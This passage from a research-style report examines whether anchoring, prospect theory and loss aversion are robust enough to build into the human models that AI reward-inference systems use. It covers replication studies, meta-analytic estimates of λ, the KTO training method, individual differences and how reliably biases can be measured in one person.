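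The form of the answer may matter more to a designer than the theory behind anchoring. Anchoring vanished in the two studies where Röseler and colleagues replaced typed numbers with a visual scale or a choice between two options. If this holds up, a system that learns from comparisons may not need the anchoring term that a system learning from ratings needs.

### A $20 item and an $80 anchor

Suppose a person values an item at $20, has just seen a price of $80, and gives that price a weight w of 0.1. They state a value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = $26. A model that ignores anchoring treats $26 as the person's true value and overestimates it by $6.

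A model that includes anchoring solves the formula for the true value. If it assumes the correct w, it recovers the $20. If it assumes w = 0.3, it gets

$$\frac{26 - 0.3 \times 80}{1 - 0.3} \approx 2.86$$

and is wrong by about $17, nearly three times the error from ignoring the bias. Only the size of the correction is wrong. In general, a model that assumes a weight ŵ makes an error of

$$\text{inferred value} - \text{true value} = \frac{(w-\hat{w})\,(\text{anchor} - \text{true value})}{1-\hat{w}}$$

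As with the pull toward a default option, correcting for anchoring by up to about twice its true size is still better than not correcting for it. The exact limit here is ŵ = 2w/(1 + w), which is about 0.18 in the example. All three slopes that Yoon and colleagues measured are above this limit, so a designer who used any of them for this person would do worse than one who ignored anchoring. The middle slope, 0.23, gives an inferred value of about $9.90.

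A designer who is unsure of w should therefore guess low. Assuming a w of 0.1 improves the estimate whenever the true w is above about 0.05. The error is proportional to the distance between the anchor and the true value, so an anchor of $22 would hardly matter for any reasonable w.

### Where it belongs in a model

Anchoring easily passes the replication test for factual estimates, and passes it for prices when the anchor is plausible and seems relevant. It fails the test of known size because the anchor's weight (w) ranges from about 0 to 0.6 across tasks. It also does badly on measurement in individuals. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, reports this problem for scores of personal susceptibility. A single answer can't determine the weight either, since $26 after an $80 anchor fits w = 0.1 and w = 0.3 equally well.

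Whether anchoring holds in the setting where the model will be used depends on what people see there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people who label data can be anchored by knowing other people's preferences or the system's own predictions. Both are relevant and plausible anchors, the kind most likely to have an effect. In one of two setups in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people new to the task rated chatbot responses at about 71 on average with an anchor and 63 without. Earlier ratings can also act as anchors. According to *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012), ratings on film and product sites drift toward those given just before, and the effect weakens as more votes come in between.

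Anchoring has a usable formula, and leaving it out can change the inferred reward. A model that learns from stated prices or ratings should therefore include the formula, but with w set to zero unless there is a record that the person considered a specific, plausible number on the same scale. A designer who controls the display can vary that number at random and estimate the average w from the slope of the answers, as in the price experiments. It will often be simpler to hide the number until the person has answered.

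## Are loss aversion and prospect theory robust enough to build in?

Prospect theory is robust enough to build in for choices between gambles with stated odds. Loss aversion, its best-known part, shows up in most such experiments, but its strength varies so much that a designer should estimate it or start with a low value rather than copy the textbook one. Researchers also disagree about whether these patterns are mistakes, in which case the formulas belong in the planner, or real preferences, in which case they belong in the reward function.

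### What the theory adds to a planner

A standard planner values a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes both the values and the probabilities. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now:

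$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

An exponent α below 1 makes each extra dollar matter less as amounts grow, so the step from $100 to $200 feels larger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. The loss aversion coefficient λ is how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain. In the 1992 study, the median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

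The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight that is too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which means people treat a 10% chance as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%. A 10% chance of winning $25 is then worth about $3.70 to them, more than its average payout of $2.50. A 90% chance is worth about $17, less than its average payout of $22.50. The pattern reverses for losses, where people pay extra to avoid an unlikely loss but gamble to escape a likely one. Researchers call these four tendencies the fourfold pattern.

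λ matters only when a decision involves both gains and losses. If every possible outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of all the options alike, and the rationality parameter β can absorb it. In a coin flip between winning and losing, however, someone with a λ of 2 wants a prize of at least $200 before risking $100, if we ignore the curvature from α.

### The 19-country replication

In 2020, an international team repeated most of the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They used 17 of the original 20 choices, translated them into 13 languages, and updated the sums of money. In 1979, a clear majority of people had preferred one option in 16 of those 17 choices, and a majority preferred the same option again in 15 of the 16 (94%).

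The original argument rested mostly on comparisons between pairs of choices, such as the same gamble described once in gains and once in losses. Twelve of the 13 comparisons replicated. The exception tested the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses. People split almost evenly on both choices in that pair, so they had no clear preference to reverse. But the reflection effect also replicated least often elsewhere, in 73% of the tests across pairs and countries, while the other five effects replicated in every country.

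Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77% were smaller than in the original 1979 study. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, but expected utility, an older theory with no reference point or distorted probabilities, could account for nearly half of those. Prospect theory's extra formulas therefore help with about half of the choices. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the questions to show where the older theory fails, so the formulas would probably help less often in everyday decisions.

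None of the 13 comparisons tests loss aversion, because doing so requires gambles that mix gains and losses. The replication supports the claims that people distort probabilities and that their choices depend on whether outcomes are gains or losses, but a designer can't use it to decide whether λ is 2.25, 1.3 or 1.

### How large is λ?

The loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 comes from 25 graduate students at elite American universities who answered hypothetical questions. Economists still use it to simulate financial markets.

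*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual studies vary far more widely than the interval for the mean. In an earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), the standard deviation between papers is about 0.74, and the skewed distribution that the researchers fitted puts 95% of papers between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. The recorded features of the studies, such as the type of participant and reward, explained only 14% of the variance, so a designer can't find the right λ by looking for studies that resemble the application.

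The mean is also higher than the typical person's λ, because a few people have very high values. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median for the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Publication bias seems to matter less here than for many effects. Estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

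Brown and colleagues summarize two other meta-analyses that found less loss aversion than their own. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) fitted the same version of prospect theory to the raw data behind 17 articles and got an average λ of 1.31. Brown and colleagues had used each article's own estimate, whatever its formula. Refitting has the advantage of removing differences that come only from the choice of formula, but it limited Walasek and colleagues to 19 estimates from published experiments with available data. They also left out studies that adapted the questions to earlier answers. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) studied shoppers' choices between brands, where a loss is typically a price above the one the shopper had in mind. They got a λ of 1.49 from a basic model and 1.73 from one that adjusted for differences between studies.

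λ can be interpreted only together with the rest of the formula. Some researchers fit one exponent for gains and another for losses, which makes λ depend on the unit of money. Suppose the exponents are 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and λ is 2 when amounts are in dollars. If the same amounts are written in cents, λ becomes 2 × 100^(0.8 − 0.9), or about 1.26, although the person's choices are the same. A designer who takes λ from a paper therefore also needs the rest of the formula and the units.

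How much does the wrong value matter? Suppose a person is considering a move that is equally likely to bring quieter nights or a longer commute, and is exactly torn. With loss aversion in the planner, the quiet must be worth λ times as much to them as the commute would cost them. A model that assumes a coefficient of λ̂ infers a ratio of λ̂, and a model without loss aversion infers a ratio of 1. The model with loss aversion is therefore off by a factor of λ̂/λ if it assumes too much, while the model without it is off by a factor of λ. Including the bias is better only if

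$$\hat\lambda < \lambda^2$$

Using the textbook value of 2.25 is therefore better than ignoring loss aversion only for people whose true λ is above 1.5. If the true value is 1.31, using 2.25 overstates the value of the quiet by 72%, whereas ignoring loss aversion understates it by 24%. Using the meta-analytic mean of 1.955 helps when the true λ is above 1.4, but more than a quarter of the 607 estimates are below that. A cautious guess of 1.3 helps whenever the true λ is above about 1.14.

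### The case against loss aversion

Some psychologists doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. David Gal and Derek Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that it occurs in some environments but not others. Much of the evidence outside gambling has other explanations. Collins (2019) points out in *The case against loss aversion* that inertia could explain why people demand more to give up a mug than they would pay for one, and why they stick with the options they have. A model that attributes someone's ten years on the same health plan to a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 would also predict that they refuse fair coin flips, which inertia gives no reason to expect.

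Loss aversion may also depend on the size of the stakes. In 2019, Eldad Yechiam reviewed the early studies behind the 1979 paper and concluded that people in them gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to small ones. If he is right, a constant λ fitted to large losses would exaggerate how much people mind small ones. This would be a problem for a system that learns from ordinary choices, where the loss may be a $3 delivery fee.

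Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann (2020) responded to skeptics with five samples totaling 17,720 people. They found loss aversion even for small amounts of money, though it was weaker among people who knew more about what they were choosing. Critics have since objected that the methods in such experiments may push people toward loss-averse answers. Both sides agree that circumstances change the size of the effect, which is useful for a designer to know, but they disagree about whether it ordinarily falls to zero.

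Walasek and Stewart (2015) seemed to show that loss aversion depends on the ranges of gains and losses people are offered. They asked people to accept or reject a series of coin flips and varied those ranges. When gains ran up to $40 and losses only up to $20, as in many earlier experiments, people looked loss-averse. When the ranges were equal, loss aversion disappeared, and when losses had the wider range, it reversed.

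Their explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have seen recently. If gains are spread evenly up to $40 and losses up to $20, a $20 gain ranks in the middle of the gains, while a $20 loss is the largest loss. The loss then has twice the rank of the equal gain, which looks like a λ of 2. With equal ranges the ratio is 1, and with the ranges swapped it is one half. On this theory, λ reflects the range of amounts people are shown rather than a trait of the person.

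André and de Langhe objected that Walasek and Stewart had calculated λ from different gambles in each condition, so the estimates were not comparable. When André and de Langhe used only the gambles common to all conditions, the difference in λ disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed but pointed out that people accepted very different proportions of those gambles depending on which other gambles they had seen. They also found that λ estimated from a random half of a person's accept-or-reject choices poorly predicted λ estimated from the other half.

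This exchange leaves the original claim about λ unproven, but it does little to justify using λ as a parameter in reward inference. If the surrounding options change how often people accept the same gamble, a model that leaves those options out will wrongly infer that people's preferences have changed. Someone who turns down a coin flip in a list full of generous ones might have accepted it in a list of less generous ones.

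### Taste or error?

A system that acts on inferred values needs to know whether people would endorse giving losses extra weight, as well as whether they do it. Suppose a person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) turns down a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. If the extra weight is a taste, it belongs in the reward function. Accepting would be worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25 to the person, and an assistant should decline on their behalf. If it is an error, it belongs in the planner. The flip is worth +25, and the assistant should accept, or at least explain why the person might want to.

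The person's choices are the same in both cases, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. One approach is to look for the same behavior in a task where it could only be a mistake.

Oprea (2024) designed such a task in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and chose between the boxes and a series of sure amounts. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the "mirror" version, it added up the amounts in all the boxes and paid the total divided by 100, which in this example was exactly $22.50. Both versions gave the same information and took similar work to evaluate, but the mirror carried no risk. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 could only cost the participant money.

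To measure loss aversion, Oprea filled half the boxes with a loss of $10 and half with a gain, and raised the gain in steps of $2 until the participant preferred the boxes to getting nothing. With a gain of $14, the mirror pays $2 for certain. Someone who holds out for $16 is turning down that $2, and loss aversion can't explain the choice because the mirror carries no risk of loss at $14.

The 184 people in the main experiment behaved much the same in both versions. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in the direction prospect theory predicts in one version also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth, and therefore should not count in judgments about people's welfare. In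 a human model, both λ and the probability weights would then go into the planner.

#### Were the participants confused?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) suspect that many participants never understood the mirrors. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, they reanalyzed the data and found that 75% had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The median participant among the remaining 25% valued most mirrors at exactly their payout, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. This group was also significantly more likely to show loss aversion for lotteries than for mirrors.

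Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, gives further evidence on the blog Data Colada that participants were confused. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Confusion alone can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. A person who picks values at random between $0 and $25 will average about $12.50, which is too much for boxes worth $2.50 and too little for boxes worth $22.50. Careless people will do this for both lotteries and mirrors, which could also explain why their answers to the two are correlated.

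In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea replied that the comprehension questions were meant to teach, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. The critics' result also depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors, the mean valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task that measured the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. About three quarters of all departures went in that direction, and the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations remained.

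*“Complexity” 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) defends the median as a better summary of what people do than the average. The median valuation of most mirrors stayed the same across 150 random resamplings of the data. A few very wrong answers can distort the average. Only about 3% of the error-free participants valued the mirror of a 10% chance at close to its average valuation.

These results are compatible because most people who understood the task priced mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors that tended to fit prospect theory. The dispute is about whether that minority struggled with a hard calculation or still mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Either way, the typical person who passed the comprehension test showed the prospect theory pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that complexity explains nearly all of the pattern.

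A larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. Its experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, and tested two related patterns rather than estimating λ. One was the refusal of favorable gambles with small stakes, which economists often attribute to loss aversion. The other was the common ratio effect, in which people switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one after the chances of winning both shrink by the same factor. The experiments included risk-free versions of these choices, some of which made the absence of risk more obvious, and checked whether each person had understood each task. When people weren't confused, both patterns remained strong in the risky choices but were much weaker in the risk-free ones.

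This removes much of the support for calling the patterns errors, but it doesn't show that they are tastes. Bernheim and colleagues also found that their check for misunderstandings missed many plainly wrong choices in the risk-free tasks, and a person can understand a gamble and still choose badly.

#### What a reward learner can do

None of this needs to count against prospect theory as a description of behavior. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says that the original paper did not reject the theory, and that the question is what the theory describes. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's findings support the theory. Kahneman and Tversky never considered the pattern rational. In 1979 they wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences," and they derived it partly from general features of perception,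 which are unrelated to risk.

Wakker also points out that if the pattern is an error, an analyst can use the theory's formulas to remove it from people's choices and recover what they want. A planner with a built-in bias does the same thing. But this procedure would also remove a real dislike of losses, if people have one.

A designer can have the assistant account for its uncertainty about whether λ is an error or a taste. In the coin flip to win $150 or lose $100, accepting leaves the person 25 better off if λ is an error and 25 worse off if it is a taste, so the assistant should accept only if it thinks error is more likely. In other cases, the right choice is the same either way. With a prize of $250, for example, accepting is worth +25 even if λ is a taste.

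A designer who treats loss aversion as a taste also has to decide whether it applies to each choice or to the total over many choices. Someone who turns down the $150 flip a hundred times gives up an average of $2,500 to avoid a less than 2% chance of losing money overall. Even a person who hates losses twice as much as they like gains would take all hundred flips if they thought about the total. An assistant that applies λ to each flip separately would copy the refusals, whether or not the person would still refuse after seeing the total.

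### Loss aversion in language-model training

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a widely used method for training language models, takes its form from prospect theory. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024). It needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, whereas most methods of learning from human feedback need comparisons between two answers.

The method scores an answer by r, which measures how much more likely the model has become to give it than it was before this training. The reference point z is the model's average shift away from its earlier behavior. Leaving out a scaling constant, the value of an answer is

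$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - r) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training raises this value by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The curve flattens far from the reference point, as prospect theory's value function does. Setting λ_U above λ_D would make the method loss-averse, in that it would penalize bad answers more than it rewards good ones.

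Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights on good and bad answers to 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When the data had unequal numbers of each, they recommended adjusting the weights so that the total weight of the good answers was 1 to 4/3 times that of the bad ones, which leans slightly toward gains. With ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer would count 10 to 13.3 times as much as a bad one. But they suggested giving bad answers more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

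KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from comparisons, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. This is good evidence for the training method but almost none about the people who label answers, because Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the weights to improve the resulting model rather than estimating them from people's choices. They also concluded that no single formula of this kind is best everywhere, so even KTO's performance gives no reason to copy a λ from one setting to another.

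### Which parts to include

Probability weighting has the strongest case for inclusion. It replicates across countries and has a simple formula, and researchers have pooled 812 estimates of the theory's parameters other than λ, from 52,000 people. Leaving out the weighting can change the inferred reward considerably. If a person pays $3.70 for a 10% chance at a $25 prize, a model without it would overestimate the prize's value to them at $37. But the evidence comes mostly from gambles with stated odds. A planner should include the weighting when the person has seen the probabilities, and should fit its parameter γ with 1, meaning no distortion, as an allowed value.

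A model can often omit the curvature of the value function. With an α of 0.88, a gain of $200 is worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100, which is close enough to double for most purposes. The reflection effect, which the curvature helps to explain, also has the weakest replication record of the patterns in the 1979 study. Curvature matters more when amounts differ a hundredfold, because the larger amount is worth only about 58 times as much.

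Loss aversion replicates on average for mixed gambles, but its size is not well established. The loss aversion parameter, λ, differs between people, and a handful of accept-or-reject choices won't reliably reveal an individual's value. It is also unclear how far λ carries over to other settings. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, found no credible difference in λ when people learned the odds from experience rather than from a description, but few studies had used suitable gambles.

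A designer who includes λ must also choose a reference point, and the theory doesn't supply one for every situation. Suppose an employee expects a $500 bonus and gets $300. This is a gain of $300 relative to their current wealth but a loss of $200 relative to their expectations, and a λ of 2 turns that loss into −400. Three quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected set the reference point at zero, which makes sense for a gamble in a laboratory but not for a salary.

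A planner should therefore include loss aversion only when the person faces a clear gain and a clear loss relative to a known starting point. A sensible prior for λ would start at 1, put most of its weight below 2, and allow higher values if the data support them. If the system will act on the person's behalf, it should also remain uncertain whether λ belongs in the planner or the reward function, and ask the person when the two would lead to different actions.

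## How much do people differ, and can one person's biases be measured?

People differ so much that the same bias can run in opposite directions in two people, and a short test usually can't measure one person's bias well enough to improve much on the population average. A designer could know exactly how a parameter such as the loss aversion coefficient, λ, varies across people and still not know a particular user's value.

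### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose again that someone turns down a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. If their λ is 1.955, the meta-analytic mean, the gamble is worth −$22.75 to them. Loss aversion explains the refusal, and a system learns little else from it. If their λ is 1, the gamble is worth +$25, so something else must have outweighed the gain. They may need the $100 for rent, object to gambling, or distrust whoever is offering the bet, and any of these would be useful for an assistant to know.

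A population average hides differences between people. Suppose half of the population has a λ of 1 and the other half has a λ of 2.91, for the same mean of 1.955. Under noisy rationality with a β of 0.05 per dollar, the first half accepts the flip 78% of the time and the second half 3% of the time, for an overall rate of 40%. A designer who fits a single λ to everyone's choices will get about 1.66, which reproduces the overall rate but matches neither group. With that value, a refusal looks unsurprising even from someone in the first half, where it is informative because those people usually accept.

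### How widely do biases vary?

The invented population is less extreme than it may look. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, estimated individual values of λ for about 3,000 American adults across three representative surveys. In the three surveys, 57%, 47% and 55% of people were loss-tolerant (λ below 1), compared with only 16% to 32% of university students measured with the same method.

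The answers to one question show the gap without any model. Sixty percent of the main sample accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of students. A group of 87 experts had predicted that about 30% of each sample would accept.

A third of the main sample had a λ below 0.57, and only a third had one above 1.23. If we ignore the curvature of the value function, anyone with a λ below 1.5 should take the $150 flip. So if attitudes to these small bets carried over to a $100 loss, then for at least two thirds of this sample, loss aversion alone could not explain refusing the flip.

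Some of the apparent loss tolerance is probably carelessness. According to the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), most risk tasks misclassify random choices as risk-seeking. In the survey by Chapman and colleagues, people in the bottom third of cognitive scores accepted 74% of the favorable mixed gambles and 60% of the unfavorable ones. The top third accepted 65% and 35%, so they distinguished better between good and bad bets.

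Random choice can't fully explain these results, though. People choosing at random would accept the $10 or $12 bet half the time, not 60%. They would also take an even chance of $15 over a sure $5.90 half the time, but only 39% of the sample did.

Another worry is that people were gambling with points the researchers had just given them, so losing those points may not have felt like a real loss. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people took into account that they couldn't lose their own money, and it fit the choices very poorly. Loss-tolerant people also reported more recent gambling outside the survey, although the correlation was only about 0.1.

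Earlier studies may have missed loss tolerance because most tested students, and because some offered no bets that lose money on average. Chapman and colleagues give the example of a 2011 survey of a general population in which none of the 56 gambles had a negative expected value. The survey therefore couldn't identify people who would accept such bets.

Even in student laboratories, a sizable minority of people are gain-seeking, meaning they give gains more weight than losses. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,524 participants and measured loss aversion (λ) in three ways. In one, people said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe for a fixed 20 cents a row, or for a rate that was equally likely to be 10 or 30 cents. Loss-averse people should offer less work when the rate is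 uncertain, and gain-seeking people should offer more. By this measure, 29% were gain-seeking. The share was 28% when measured by choices between lotteries, and 24% when measured by preferences between an object people had just received and an alternative.

These percentages depend on where noisy estimates fall. In the transcription task, half of the participants were indistinguishable in the data from people who weigh gains and losses equally, while about 39% were clearly loss-averse and 11% clearly gain-seeking.

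The same researchers found a real case in which an average hides opposite effects. Participants received an object, such as a thermos, and could ask to swap it for another. In one condition the researchers respected the choice, and in the other they forced a swap with 50% probability. If people compare what they get with what they expected, a loss-averse person who tries to keep the object will dislike the uncertainty. The risk of a forced swap should therefore make loss-averse people more willing to swap and gain-seeking people less willing.

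On average, the risk of a forced swap made no difference, with about 38% asking to swap either way. But the effect depended on a person's λ, which the researchers had estimated earlier from a different pair of objects. On their fitted line, the effect is about −23 percentage points at a λ of 0.5 and +21 at a λ of 2.5. A designer who saw only the average would conclude that expectations don't matter and leave them out of the planner. The theory fits imperfectly, since it predicts that the effect changes sign at a λ of 1, and the change occurred at about 1.5.

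People also differ in which biases they have. *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2020) tested a representative panel of more than 800 American adults for 17 biases, including present bias, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy. The median person showed 10 of them, only about one in twenty showed fewer than 6, and nobody showed all 17. These counts depend on a generous definition of bias, which included any measured departure from the rational benchmark, however small.

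A designer can predict little about someone's biases from their age, education or test scores. Stango and Zinman found more variation in the number of biases within the most educated group than between the most and least educated groups. A person's biases also predict one another only weakly. The average correlation between two biases was 0.13, rising to 0.25 for biases of a related kind. The published version of their work condenses the 17 biases and three standard measures of risk and time preferences into four underlying factors. Four scores are easier to estimate than 17 biases, but they leave out much of what is particular to each bias.

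### Sorting people into types

A mixture model is one way to represent such differences. It assumes that the population contains a few types of people, each with its own parameters, and estimates the parameters and the share of each type together. For one person, it then calculates

$$P(\text{type } k \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{\pi_k\, P(\text{choices} \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, P(\text{choices} \mid j)}$$

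where π_k is the share of type k in the population. In the invented population, a person starts with a 50% chance of being the loss-averse type. That type refuses the $150 flip 97% of the time and the other type 22% of the time, so one refusal raises the probability to 81%. A second refusal of a similar flip raises it to 95%. The remaining 5% matters, because for that type the refusals are evidence of something else the person wants.

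Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, fitted a mixture model to three experiments with real money, two in Switzerland and one in China. In each experiment, roughly 80% of people distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes. The rest weighted probabilities close to their stated values and came close to maximizing their average winnings. The model assigned nearly everyone to one of these two types with a probability close to 1.

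This complicates the case for building in probability weighting. If someone pays $3 for a 10% chance at a prize, a planner that assumes the standard weighting, in which people treat 10% as about 19%, infers that the prize is worth about $16 to them. But for the one person in five who doesn't distort probabilities, the prize is worth $30. A planner that allows for both types can move toward the right value as evidence comes in, while one with a fixed average weighting can't.

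Bruhin and colleagues argue that applied work should use a mix of theories because their participants sorted cleanly into types. That is a good reason, but the participants made many choices between gambles, which few real users will do. Someone who is clearly classified in one experiment also may not fall into the same type a year later.

### Why a universal bias can be hard to measure in one person

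A measure is reliable to the extent that it ranks people in the same order when researchers repeat it. Anchoring is a strong, well-replicated bias, but it doesn't give reliable scores for individuals. Röseler and colleagues collected data from 41 anchoring studies with 9,825 people, who each answered several anchored questions. They scored how strongly each answer moved toward its anchor and checked whether people who were susceptible on one question were also susceptible on the others. The average correlation was only about 0.13, and it was no higher in studies with larger anchoring effects.

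The explanation is that a large average effect and a reliable ranking need different things. An effect is easy to detect when it is large compared with the noise. A ranking is reliable when the differences between people are large compared with the noise:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance}}$$

Suppose that the weight people give to an anchor, w, averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across people, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.10. More than 99% of people will then score above zero, so the effect appears in nearly everyone. But the reliability, which is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, is only 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. Hedge, Powell and Sumner named this the "reliability paradox" in 2018. Researchers tend to favor tasks in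 which everyone responds alike, and those tasks are poor at distinguishing people.

Some of the error in anchoring scores comes from how researchers calculate them. A common score is (estimate − anchor)/(true value − anchor), which equals 1 − w if the person would otherwise have given the true value. Most people don't know the true value, so the score reflects both their ignorance of it and their susceptibility to the anchor. For example, the Rio Grande is 1,885 miles long. Someone who believes it is 2,500 miles, and who completely ignores an anchor of 5,000, will answer 2,500 and score 0.80, so they appear to have a w of 0.2. Someone who believes it is 1,000 miles and also ignores the anchor appears to have a negative w.

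A few studies did produce consistent scores, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that most of these scores measured anchoring. In studies that gave people only high anchors, for example, someone who tends to give large numbers will look susceptible on every question. A reward learner could make the same mistake with a user who always sees high suggested prices and names high prices, because that user may be strongly anchored or may just want the products.

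### How much to trust a score

When a measure is unreliable, an extreme score is likely to be partly luck, so the best estimate of the person's true value lies closer to the average. The standard correction, called shrinkage, is

$$\text{estimate} = \text{mean} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{score} - \text{mean})$$

At a reliability of 0.2, a score 2 standard deviations above the mean supports an estimate only 0.4 standard deviations above it. In the anchoring example, a person with that score would have a raw w of about 0.52, which would mean an anchor affects them nearly twice as much as it affects the average person, but their estimated w is only about 0.34. The test also barely reduces the uncertainty about this person's true w, since its standard deviation falls only from 0.05 to about 0.045.

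Whether low reliability is a problem depends on its cause. If people hardly differ, as in this example, a designer can use the average for everyone and be only slightly wrong. If they differ a lot but the test is too noisy to detect it, the average will be badly wrong for many people, and the designer won't be able to tell which ones. Researchers don't yet know which is true of anchoring. Röseler and colleagues suggest that anchors may affect everyone equally, that susceptibility may change rapidly, or that there may be no such trait. For loss aversion, the evidence suggests that people do differ, so using the average is riskier.

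### Are bias and risk measures stable?

A designer who wants to measure a person's bias once and reuse the result needs scores that stay stable over time. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, tested 845 adults twice, three years apart, on 25 biases, counting opposite errors such as overconfidence and underconfidence separately. The share of people with each bias changed by only 2 percentage points on average. Individual rankings were much less stable, with an average correlation of 0.33 between the two rounds. Loss aversion was more stable than most, at 0.47. Present bias over money had a correlation of 0.04, so first-round scores were almost useless for predicting second-round scores.

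The title refers to a corrected figure. Stango and Zinman used people's other biases to estimate how far random measurement error had lowered the correlations, and the corrected average was about 0.80. This assumes that errors in different tests are unrelated, which could fail if, say, a careless person answers every test badly in the same way. If the correction is right, biases are fairly stable traits that the tests measure poorly, which is encouraging for a system that can observe a person many times. But correcting the group's correlation doesn't make any individual's score more accurate, so a designer with one short test should shrink each score toward the group average using the uncorrected correlation of 0.33.

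Chapman and colleagues retested λ after about six months and found a correlation of 0.38. The classification stayed the same for 71% of the people first classified as loss-tolerant and 67% of those first classified as loss-averse. Since the sample split about evenly, random classification would have matched the first result about 50% of the time. Roughly three people in ten switched categories, and a planner that relied on the first test would correct for their bias in the wrong direction.

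Measures meant to capture the same trait also disagree. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 358 measures of risk preference, with data from 579,114 people. Agreement between measures was low. People's own reports of how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do, were more stable over time than their behavior in tasks such as choosing between gambles. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults and found only weak correlations between self-reports and behavioral tasks. The self-reports shared a general factor that was very stable over time and was related to how often people did risky things in daily life.

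This is awkward for reward inference, which relies mainly on behavior. Asking people about their attitude to risk would probably give a more stable answer than estimating it from a few gambles, but it wouldn't provide a value for λ. Someone who avoids risks may dislike losses, overestimate the chance of losing, or have little money to spare, and each would belong in a different part of the model.

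Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated λ for the same people from lottery choices and from the transcription task, and the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.09. Noise lowers such correlations, but probably not by this much. Two measures of the same trait would correlate at 0.4 if each had a reliability of 0.4. The transcription estimate also predicted how people responded to an experimental change in their expectations about pay, but the lottery estimate did not. A designer should therefore estimate λ from choices as similar as possible to the ones the system will interpret.

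### Borrowing information from other people

Hierarchical models are the usual way to estimate parameters for individuals who have each provided little data. They assume that everyone has their own value of a parameter and that these values come from a common distribution, such as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model estimates μ, σ and all the individual values together. Each person's estimate is then a compromise between their own behavior and the population mean. In the simplest case, the weight on a person's own data is

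$$\text{weight} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

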